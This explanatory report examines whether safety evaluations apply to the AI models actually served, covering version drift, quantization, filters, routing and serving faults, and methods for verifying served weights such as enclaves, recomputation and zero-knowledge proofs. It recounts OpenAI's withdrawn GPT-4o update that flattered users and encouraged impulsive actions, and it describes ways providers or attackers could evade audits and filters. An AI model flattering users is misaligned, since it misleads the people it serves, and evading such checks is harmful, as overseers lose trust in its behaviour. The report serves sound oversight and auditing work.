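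Anthropic came closest to identifying the model version it tested. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its documentation has given each model an identifier that refers to one fixed version. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran the evaluations on the final released version. But customers must rely on Anthropic's assurance that their requests reach that version. *Auditing a Moving Target* adds that Anthropic's promise of a fixed version does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

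Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available, so a tester can record the hash and request the same deployment months later. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link in their sample and evidence that such links are practical. However, Replicate supplies the hash, so the customer still has to trust that Replicate's machines are running the matching files.

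One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. This is a weaker safeguard than having two people score the companies separately. The researchers searched for counterexamples for every question on which all the companies scored zero. They stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct, since a company may keep excellent records that it does not publish.

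*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reached a similar conclusion about seven developers and six hosts. It checked public documents for three things: the name of the version the developer tested, a version identifier visible through the API, and an explanation of which changes would lead to a new evaluation or limit what an old one covers. No company provided all three.

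The researchers also ran four small tests, one of which repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied over time, between languages and between services offering DeepSeek-V3. They could not explain this variation, because no public information linked each service to a specific evaluated version. Server load can change a model's output even at temperature 0, so a different answer on day 30 would not prove that anyone had updated the model.

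OpenAI's older API returns an identifier more detailed than the model name, a code called system_fingerprint, which is supposed to show which configuration produced each response. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt to six model names, always with the same account and settings. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and a dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163.

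OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, so the 163 codes may not correspond to 163 different behaviours. But because the code changes so often, an auditor cannot use it to tell whether anything important has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "unbound" if later users cannot work out from the model's name which configuration the claim was about. Such a claim may be true of the system the testers examined, but nobody can tell which other systems it applies to.

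Outsiders who run their own tests may also be violating a developer's terms of service. Six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in those terms, either directly or through broad bans on using the service to compete with them.

### Scores from versions that users never get

Even Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 does not tie every score to the released model. Abraham and Bucknall write that for some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

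Suppose three versions of a model solve 41%, 52% and 46% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer has set a safety limit of 60% and releases the third version. Reporting 52% is prudent, because test scores are noisy and someone might later remove the safeguards or find a better way to prompt the model. If the highest score is below the limit, the developer has some room for error.

If a published score of 52% is the maximum across several checkpoints, an outsider who tests the released model and gets 46% cannot tell whether the test went wrong or the published score came from another version. The maximum is also a poor baseline for judging updates. If the next model scores 50%, the capability will seem to have fallen by 2 points when it has risen by 4. The maximum is not an upper limit for later checkpoints either, since further training could push the score above 52%.

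When several versions of a model are tested for refusals, the cautious choice is to report the lowest refusal rate, because reporting the highest would make the released model look safer than it is. A developer could keep the benefit of reporting the highest score by also publishing the released version's score.

### How the tested and served systems come to differ

The table lists common differences and whether an auditor could detect them by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights in use.

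| Difference | Would the hashes differ? |
|---|---|
| The developer serves a later checkpoint | Yes |
| The developer does more post-training | Yes |
| The weights have lower numerical precision | Yes, if the second hash covers the converted weights |
| The system prompt or filter is different | No |
| A router sends the request to another model | Yes, if the auditor hashes the model that answered |
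| The serving software has a fault | No |

A developer may test a model during training and then release a later checkpoint. Later training can remove many refusals even when it does not target safety, as it did in Lu and colleagues' experiment. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's responses alone cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update. Developers can also update a model this way without changing its name. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that the company repeated the post-training of V4-Flash in July 2026 and served the result under the same API name.

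**Lower numerical precision.** Companies can save memory and time by quantizing a model. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so quantization to four bits changes many weights slightly. The effect on refusals depends partly on how close the model already was to complying. A model gives each possible next word a score, and the ratio of two words' probabilities is

p("Sorry") / p("Dear") = e^(difference between their scores).

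If these are the only two options and "Sorry" scores 2.2 higher, the model refuses 90% of the time. If quantization reduces the gap to 1.1, it refuses only 75% of the time. If the gap were originally 7, the same reduction of 1.1 would lower the refusal rate only from 99.9% to 99.7%, but failures would become three times as common. Quantization could also widen the gap and make the model refuse more often.

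There is little direct evidence about how numerical precision affects safety. Singh's comparisons of compressed models did not test refusals, and the jailbreak survey that Verma cites did not separate the effects of numerical differences from those of different default settings. A developer therefore has to repeat the safety tests at the precision that users get.

Outsiders often do not know the numerical precision at which a model is served. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a company could secretly substitute a lower-quality model to cut costs. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model. It serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision. An auditor who hashes the stored file can still miss a change in precision,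 because the software may convert the weights after loading them.

**System prompts and filters.** *Auditing a Moving Target* reports that Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. The hash of the weights would have stayed the same even if the filter blocked many more requests. Filtering can also depend on which service people use. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API lacks. DeepSeek's app reviews conversations for safety risks, but developers using its API have to turn on a similar check themselves.

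A filter can also fail because the developer updates the model but not the filter. Some filters are classifiers that take embeddings as input, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues artificially shifted these embeddings by about one degree. The chance that the classifier ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifier made 72% of its errors with high confidence, so monitoring confidence might not have revealed the problem. A real update could shift the embeddings differently, but a developer who changes the model should still retest the filter.

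Customers may not know which instructions or filters are active. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two services that offered a model under the same name. About one in ten refusals on one service, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or the service may have added it where the customer couldn't see it.

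A system may route easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Suppose the tested model fails on 2% of harmful requests, but the router sends one harmful request in ten to a model that fails on 20%. The overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, almost double the published 2%. Companies also redirect old names to new models. In October 2026, Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, notes that Together AI's service called "DeepSeek-V3" ran a later version of the weights, V3-0324.

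**Hardware and serving software.** *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that samples answers from a service and flags changes in their distribution. In November 2025, nearly every check of the open model Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra triggered an alert, while the developer's own hosted version stayed stable. In December, another host, Parasail, confirmed that an alert had coincided with a move to a different hardware provider after a machine failed.

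Outsiders can sometimes measure a change in a model's behaviour without being able to explain it. *Auditing a Moving Target* tested how much GPT-4.1 would invest in a start-up when only the founders' names and universities varied. In September 2025, the model offered founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than the others. A year later, the model with the same dated identifier offered them €12,966 more. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model, but no document shows that this caused the difference.

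### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes to post-training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

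The new model passed its checks before launch. It generally scored well on OpenAI's behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user rather than give honest advice. Repeating those tests on the served model probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

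OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first notice about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

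The update involved new post-training, so a hash of the served weights would have changed. Auditors comparing hashes would have known at once that earlier results might no longer apply, though not that the new model was sycophantic. They would not have detected Sunday's change to the system prompt this way, although it also altered the model's behaviour. After the rollback, a match with the old hash would have shown that users had the earlier weights again.

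OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates, and to let problems with a model's general behaviour block a launch.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
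- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer, for example.
- New code released on 25 and 26 August exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The fault sometimes made the software choose the wrong candidates for the next word, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

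A workaround for a numerical precision problem had been hiding the compiler fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word at temperature 0. One part of the calculation used 16 bits and another used 32, so the two could give different results for which word was most probable. Engineers added the workaround, then removed it in August 2025, when they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

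A fault like this could affect safety, although Anthropic does not report any effect on refusals. In the example with "Sorry" at 90% and "Dear" at 10%, dropping the most probable word leaves only "Dear", so the model would write the fraudulent email.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. The evaluations missed them partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. The routing error was also hard to see in an average. If it had raised the failure rate by 10 percentage points on 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would have risen by only 0.08 points. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message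 sent to the wrong type of server.

An auditor's findings would also have depended on where the auditor bought access. The corrupted output and the compiler fault did not affect other companies' platforms, and the routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service.

A hash of the weights would not have revealed the corrupted output or the compiler fault, because both arose in the software that turns the model's calculations into text. Anthropic does not say whether the servers for long texts used different weights. If they did, a hash would have exposed the misrouting only if it came from the server that handled a misrouted request. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

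### Ten releases called deepseek-chat

Between May 2024 and December 2025, DeepSeek announced ten releases under the API name "deepseek-chat", from V2-0517 to V3.2. The name moved to V2.5-1210 on 10 December 2024 and, 16 days later, to V3. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name to V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

DeepSeek listed these changes in a public change log, whereas the GPT-4o update was silent. But a company whose software requested "deepseek-chat" would have received each new model automatically, and might not have noticed unless someone read the log. The ten entries cover ability much more than safety. Several include scores for mathematics or coding, but none includes a refusal rate.

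A hash of the served weights would have changed whenever the weights did. Auditors would have learned little from it about the announced releases beyond what was already in the log. It would have been more useful between announcements, to check that DeepSeek had made no other changes to the weights.

Even if the hashes had matched, the behaviour could have differed. From August 2025, the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" referred to two modes of the same model, and only "deepseek-reasoner" wrote out its reasoning before answering. The model might refuse different requests when it reasons first, so an evaluation has to specify the mode as well as the weights.

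### Why providers want to change systems quickly

Freezing a system after its evaluation would keep its faults in place. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt within days of the launch, and a rule requiring a full evaluation before every such change could have delayed the fix. Filters also need quick updates when attackers find a new jailbreak. Ristea and Mavroudis accept that many changes are normal maintenance or safety improvements. Keeping old versions available would help auditors repeat their tests but also leave old weaknesses open to attackers.

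Full disclosure also creates security risks. If a developer published the exact rules of a filter, an attacker could rewrite a harmful request on a private computer until it passed, without sending suspicious requests to the developer. Even a notice that a filter had changed might prompt attackers to try old jailbreaks again. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to stricter disclosure for commercial reasons too, because it would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to make changes.

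Security is a much stronger reason to withhold the contents of a filter or system prompt than to hide the fact that one has changed. A developer could publish a version number, a date and a cryptographic commitment to the full configuration without revealing the text. The commitment would need to include a secret random value, since attackers could otherwise guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash. Trusted auditors could inspect the text in private and confirm that it matched the commitment. They would still need technical proof that the machines were using that configuration, and a rule for deciding which changes require a new evaluation.

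## How can an auditor check which weights are being served?

An auditor can check which weights a provider is serving only if each response comes with evidence that ties it to the hash of the evaluated checkpoint. Abraham and Bucknall found that companies' public documents do not supply this evidence. Researchers have proposed four ways to produce it: signed model files, attested hardware, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs. Recomputation looks closest to practical use for large models. Signed files require few resources but do not cover individual responses. Attested hardware can cover more of the system, but the best-documented prototype runs a small model slowly. The zero-knowledge systems with published timings take many minutes per token.

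### Tying a response to a hash

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor tests a checkpoint and calculates its hash.
2. The developer publishes the hash with the test results, as a commitment to that checkpoint.
3. The provider sends each later response with evidence that weights with this hash produced it.
4. Users or auditors check the evidence, either for every response or for a random sample.

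Suppose the provider handles step 3 by printing the hash beneath each answer. The hash is a public string, so the provider's software can print it beneath an answer from any model. The printed hash would stay the same if the provider switched to a four-bit copy to save money, or if a router sent the request to the wrong servers. In step 4, the auditor would only be comparing the published hash with a copy of itself.

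A digital signature on the label would help a little. The provider signs the label with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This proves that the provider issued the label and that nobody altered it afterwards, which could matter in court if the label turned out to be false. But the signature is not evidence that the label is true.

Step 1 can also fail if the auditor tested the model through an API and the developer supplied the hash afterwards, because the auditor does not know whether the hash belongs to the model that answered the test prompts. The auditor needs either the weights file itself or, during the evaluation, the same kind of evidence that users get later.

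### Signed model files

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signing AI models with tools already used for ordinary software. The developer writes down claims about things such as the model's training data, code, seeds and test results, adds the hash of the model file, and signs the whole statement. The signature binds the signer's key to the claims and to the exact bytes of the file. Someone who downloads the file can calculate its hash and compare it with the signed one to confirm that the claims are about this file, not another with the same name.

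An organisation could run this check automatically before using any model. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run hidden code when it loads. The system quarantines the checkpoint and records what is missing. Because a model can come with its own loading code, the signed hash has to cover that code as well as the weights. The proposal is a position paper, and its experiments are still to come.

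A developer can sign a false claim, and a model with a backdoor can have a valid signature. The bigger problem for an auditor is that the signature covers a stored file. It does not show which file a server loaded, whether the software then converted the weights to lower precision, or which model produced a particular answer. A signed file may be enough for a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, because the company controls those steps, but someone who sends requests to an API does not.

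### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to tie both the evaluation and the later answers to a hash. The evaluation works like this:

1. When the enclave starts, a secure chip hashes the firmware and the software that it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
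2. The software in the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the public key, using a secret key that nobody should be able to extract.
4. The developer and the auditor check this signature and compare the measurements with those of the published software, which anyone can rebuild and inspect.
5. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test code and data, so that only the enclave can read them.
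6. The enclave hashes the weights, code and data, runs the tests, and publishes a signed report that binds these hashes to the score.

To serve users, a new enclave downloads the report from a public log and loads the weights, stopping if their hash does not match the one in the report. Each answer comes with a fresh signed report that links the weights, the audit score, the prompt and the answer. The same program loads the weights, generates the answer and produces the hash. If a provider rewrote that program to report a false hash, the measurements would change and the user's check would fail.

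Schnabl and colleagues also consider providers that compress a model after its evaluation, which changes the hash. An enclave can compress the model and sign a statement that the file with the new hash came from the file with the old one. They suggest that an audit of the compressed model could then stand in for an audit of the full one. However, the statement only establishes where the compressed file came from, so an auditor would still need to check whether compression changed the model's refusals.

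The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud service. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared it with ordinary machines.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
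| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed generation by only about 10%, but it needed a larger rented machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Per token, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because this type of enclave has to run the model on an ordinary processor. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.) The GPU was more accurate, but it ran the uncompressed 16-bit model, so the difference doesn't show that enclaves make models worse.

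Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with enclave support to cost as little as five times the normal amount, but they have not built one. They also note that the enclaves on these GPUs could not spread a model across several chips, which rules out the largest models.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a way to protect a large serving system without putting all of it inside an enclave. One server decrypts each user's message, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again. On the servers that run the model, only a small loader program can decrypt the weights and the messages. The other software on those servers can change often because it never has access to the decrypted data. A security chip hashes each stage of the loader's start-up, and a separate key server releases the decryption keys only if the hashes match the approved software.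 The loader also rejects any program for the AI chips that an internal server has not signed, and that server signs a program only after several engineers have reviewed its code.

Anthropic designed this system mainly to keep weights and messages secret, and described it as early research. But the key server could also help an auditor check which weights are being served. If an independent auditor ran the server and released only the key to the evaluated checkpoint, the loader could not decrypt any other weights. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which outside parties check the code and run their own key servers. It has also considered having the loader run the model only with a signature from a safety filter, which would extend the check beyond the weights.

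### Recomputation

In recomputation, a verifier runs the evaluated checkpoint on the user's prompt and compares the result with what the user received. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The provider logs every prompt and response, with the sampling seed and model version, and a separate server reruns a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. The system is designed to catch an intruder who hides stolen weights inside ordinary answers, but it can also reveal a wrong model or a software fault.

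The verifier feeds the model the prompt and the complete original answer together. In one pass, the model calculates scores for every possible token at each position, based on the original text before it, so a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the next. If the verifier generated the answer again instead, rounding would sooner or later change a word, and everything after it would differ because the model would be continuing a different sentence. According to *DiFR*, processing existing text is also often three to five times as fast as generating new text.

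The verifier still has to decide whether a mismatch is harmless. A common sampling method adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes these random numbers, so the verifier can reproduce them. If ℓ is a token's score, g its random number and T the temperature, the method in *DiFR* measures

gap = (ℓ + Tg for the verifier's choice) − (ℓ + Tg for the provider's token).

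The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same. For example, at T = 1, the verifier's copy might give "Sorry" a score of 2.2 and "Dear" a score of 0, while the provider's answer began with "Dear".

- If the random numbers are 0.1 for "Sorry" and 2.2 for "Dear", the totals are 2.3 and 2.2. The gap is only 0.1, so a rounding difference might have tipped the choice.
- If the random numbers are 0.9 and 0.4, the totals are 3.1 and 0.4. The gap is 2.7, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

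The verifier caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with the range from honest runs on different chips and software. Over 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, and often more than 95% still match when there is a minor fault. The verifier therefore needs hundreds or thousands of tokens to detect such a fault.

*DiFR* reports tests on three open models, with about a million tokens for each set-up. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty set-up looks more suspicious than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

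| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored intermediate results compressed to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

These figures allow for any rate of false alarms. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, near-perfect detection took about 1,000 tokens for the compressed weights and 10,000 for the compressed intermediate results. The small temperature change was hard to detect because honest runs on different GPUs already varied. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

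Using the seed also makes the check harder to cheat. A simpler test measures only the average probability of the provider's tokens. The researchers beat that test by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched the original's. The simpler test's detection rate fell almost to chance, while the method that used the seed kept working.

The experiments covered compression, wrong settings and sampling bugs, so they do not show how quickly the method would detect a replaced checkpoint. A model from a new pretraining run would presumably be easy to catch, because its scores would differ on almost every token. A lightly fine-tuned model that behaves differently only on rare prompts could be much harder to catch, because the verifier's sample might include none of those prompts.

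The rarer the fault, the more responses the verifier must check. If 1% of responses come from the wrong model, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. For a fault as rare as the routing error that initially affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, the sample would need about 570 responses. The verifier must also recognise the bad response, which may be difficult if it is only a few words long. Rerunning 1% of all traffic at a third of the cost of generating it would add about 0.3% to the provider's computing bill.

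Anyone can already use the method on open models by setting the temperature to 0, which removes the need for a seed. In November 2025, *DiFR* checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's and SiliconFlow's results were consistent with the precision each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that something has changed, but not necessarily the weights. A dishonest provider could also use the right model only for requests at temperature 0, so checking ordinary traffic requires the provider to share its seeds and sampling method.

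Providers can make the check far more sensitive by sending a compressed record of the model's activations with each answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this detected four-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. But the record shows only that the right model processed the text. A provider could write an answer with another model, run the text through the evaluated one, and send a valid record. This would let a malicious provider tamper with answers, though it would not save money, because the provider still has to run the evaluated model. An auditor can expose such tampering by comparing tokens using the seed.

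### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Researchers have already applied zero-knowledge proofs to training steps. Such proofs could also show that the committed weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. Users would not need to trust a chip maker or the provider's logs.

Speed is the main obstacle. *DiFR* cites two systems with published timings from 2024 and 2025:

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
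|---|---|---|
| zkTorch (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds (13 minutes) per pass through the model, plus 986 seconds for the commitment |

At zkLLM's speed, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days. The GPU in the enclave experiment generated 202 tokens per second with a model similar in size to zkTorch's. That is roughly 500,000 times as fast as zkTorch's proofs, although the hardware was different.

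Newer systems may be much faster. At AViD, a May 2026 workshop on verifying AI development, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described progress over the previous two years. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary, calls real-time proofs for frontier models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". Until then, a provider could commit to all its answers and prove only those an auditor picks at random, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for training steps.

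### Anthropic's inference verification

In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a specific set of weights. On 19 October that year, it announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that the prototype was running on its own systems for answering real requests and checking that outputs came from specific weights.

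While building the prototype, Anthropic also started signing all the token traffic inside its systems. These signatures have caught one fault, which the company describes as extremely rare and benign. Signatures can reveal that text was altered as it passed between machines, but they do not show which model wrote it, which is what the prototype is for.

Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference". It wants high assurance that nothing has tampered with the stream of tokens, and it says there are several ways to achieve this, while the old name suggested a narrower approach. The new name also better describes a statistical method, because a low average gap is strong evidence that the right model produced the answers, but not a cryptographic proof.

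Anthropic reported all of this itself. The announcement does not describe the method or give detection rates, false-alarm rates or the share of traffic that the prototype checks. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both of the 2025 recomputation papers, so the prototype may use a similar method, but the company does not say so. An outside auditor could test the prototype by asking Anthropic to send some requests to a slightly different checkpoint without warning the team that runs the check. If the prototype flagged those requests and few others, that would be much better evidence that it works than the one benign fault. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside testers usually get, and these evaluators would be well placed to run the test.

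### Comparing the methods

| Method | What people have to trust | Cost | Who needs the weights | What it can cover besides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | The signer, and whoever loads the file | Very low | Whoever checks the file | Loading code and other signed files, but nothing after loading |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker, its keys and the machine's physical security | 2.2 times an ordinary processor and 48 times a GPU in the 2025 prototype | Only the enclave | Any prompt, filter or router inside the measured software |
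| Recomputation | Complete logs, an unpredictable sample and an honest verifier | Low, if the verifier checks a sample | The verifier | System prompts, plus filters and routers that the verifier also reruns |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the proof software | Very high in 2024 and 2025 systems | Only the provider | Only the calculations that the proof includes |

None of these methods covers filters or routing automatically. If a provider turned off a filter that used to block fraudulent emails, the model's tokens would still match the evaluated checkpoint, so recomputing them would not reveal the change. The verifier would also have to run the filter on the logged text and check that the provider had blocked what it should have. System prompts are easier to check because they are part of the model's input. If the provider changed the prompt without recording the change, the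 verifier would rerun the model with the wrong text, and the gaps between the verifier's results and the provider's would grow.

With attested hardware, the developer can include the prompt and filter in the measured software, so that changing either changes the measurements. A router could still send some requests to an ordinary machine running another model. Those answers would lack a valid report, so users would be protected only if their software rejected them.

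To cover the whole system, the developer can hash the weights, system prompt, filter, routing rules and settings separately, then hash the list of hashes. The final hash changes whenever any component changes, and an auditor can compare the lists to find which one. The auditor could then see, for example, that the developer had replaced a filter but kept the evaluated weights.

Combining methods can offset some of their weaknesses. Recomputation normally requires the verifier to have the weights, which a developer of a closed model will not give outsiders. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verification server in an enclave. An auditor could then confirm that the enclave held the evaluated checkpoint and receive the test results without seeing the weights. The enclave's slowness would matter less because it would process only a sample of the traffic and no user would be waiting.

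### Physical attacks, makers' keys and missing logs

More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop on 17 May 2026. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, the research organisations that ran it, say that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Participants also discussed several serious objections.

The company under audit may control the building where the machines are kept. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Someone who can open a machine may be able to extract secrets or bypass the protections. Anthropic's 2025 design left this problem to its compute providers, partly because methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established.

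Speakers at the workshop responded with ways to make secret attacks harder. Protective enclosures could block tampering or at least record it. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented methods that monitor physical properties of the hardware for signs of interference. Such measures can help an auditor even if they don't stop every attack, because if tampering leaves a permanent record, a company that expects inspections risks exposure each time it tries.

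Attestation also requires trusting the hardware maker. Anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could forge a convincing report for a machine running any software. At the workshop, Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots proposed open-source hardware that outsiders could inspect more easily, and Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed cheaper ways to prove mathematically that hardware and software designs are free of certain flaws. An open design would make hidden flaws easier to find, but someone would still have to protect the keys and confirm that the factory had followed the design.

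Another response, suggested by Schnabl and colleagues, is to repeat an audit on hardware from several makers. To produce a false result, an attacker would then have to compromise every system that a user relied on. But each system holds a copy of the weights and the test questions, so compromising any one of them could leak both.

The most powerful models have several terabytes of weights, and current enclave systems are generally unsuitable for running them at scale, according to the workshop summary. Amean Asad of Confidential AI discussed possible near-term solutions. Replacing the chips in existing data centres would also be slow and expensive. Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research institute, outlined an alternative in which machines would respond to challenges about what is in their memory, or prove that they had erased it.

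Recomputation avoids these hardware problems, but it can check only the traffic in the log. A provider could answer some users with an untested model and leave those conversations out of the log. Anjay Friedman of RAND led a workshop session on how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely. Other participants are developing sensors that measure the power consumption of AI chips from outside, which might reveal activity missing from the logs. The readings are too coarse to identify a set of weights, but this also makes them less likely to leak a company's secrets.

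Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a more complete solution to missing logs. A device on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world would hash all the data passing through and send only the hashes to the auditor. The auditor could later pick a hash and require the company to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. The auditor would have a hash even for a response that the company had omitted from its log.

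The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. The device splits the light in the optical cable, so the company can see everything the auditor receives and confirm that it consists only of correct hashes. Where the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, so neither can control the result. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification and estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The company would have to store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement required, and inspectors would have to make sure there were no other cables.

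Such equipment may be worth the trouble for governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty. An auditor worried about a careless provider or an ordinary fault can start more simply, by sending requests from regular customer accounts, keeping the answers, and later checking that each one appears in the provider's log. If the provider leaves out 1% of conversations at random, 460 such requests have a 99% chance of revealing at least one omission, as long as the provider cannot tell which accounts belong to the auditor.

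## When does a retrained or updated model need a new safety evaluation?

Most current rules call for a new evaluation when a model's capabilities or risks change materially, and they mostly let developers decide what counts as material. These rules work poorly for retraining, because a retrained model can have the same average scores as the original but fail on different harmful requests.

Suppose a developer repeats all of a model's training with the same data, code and compute but a new seed. The new model gets the same average scores as the old one, and the developer wants to replace the old one with it. The EU's rules would probably require a new assessment, because they appear to treat each pretraining run as the start of a new model. California would probably require a new public report, but its law does not specify which tests the developer has to run. Developers' own policies mostly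 tie new evaluations to gains in capability, which this model does not have.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Companies can show they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

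The code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The developer identifies the risks, tests the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

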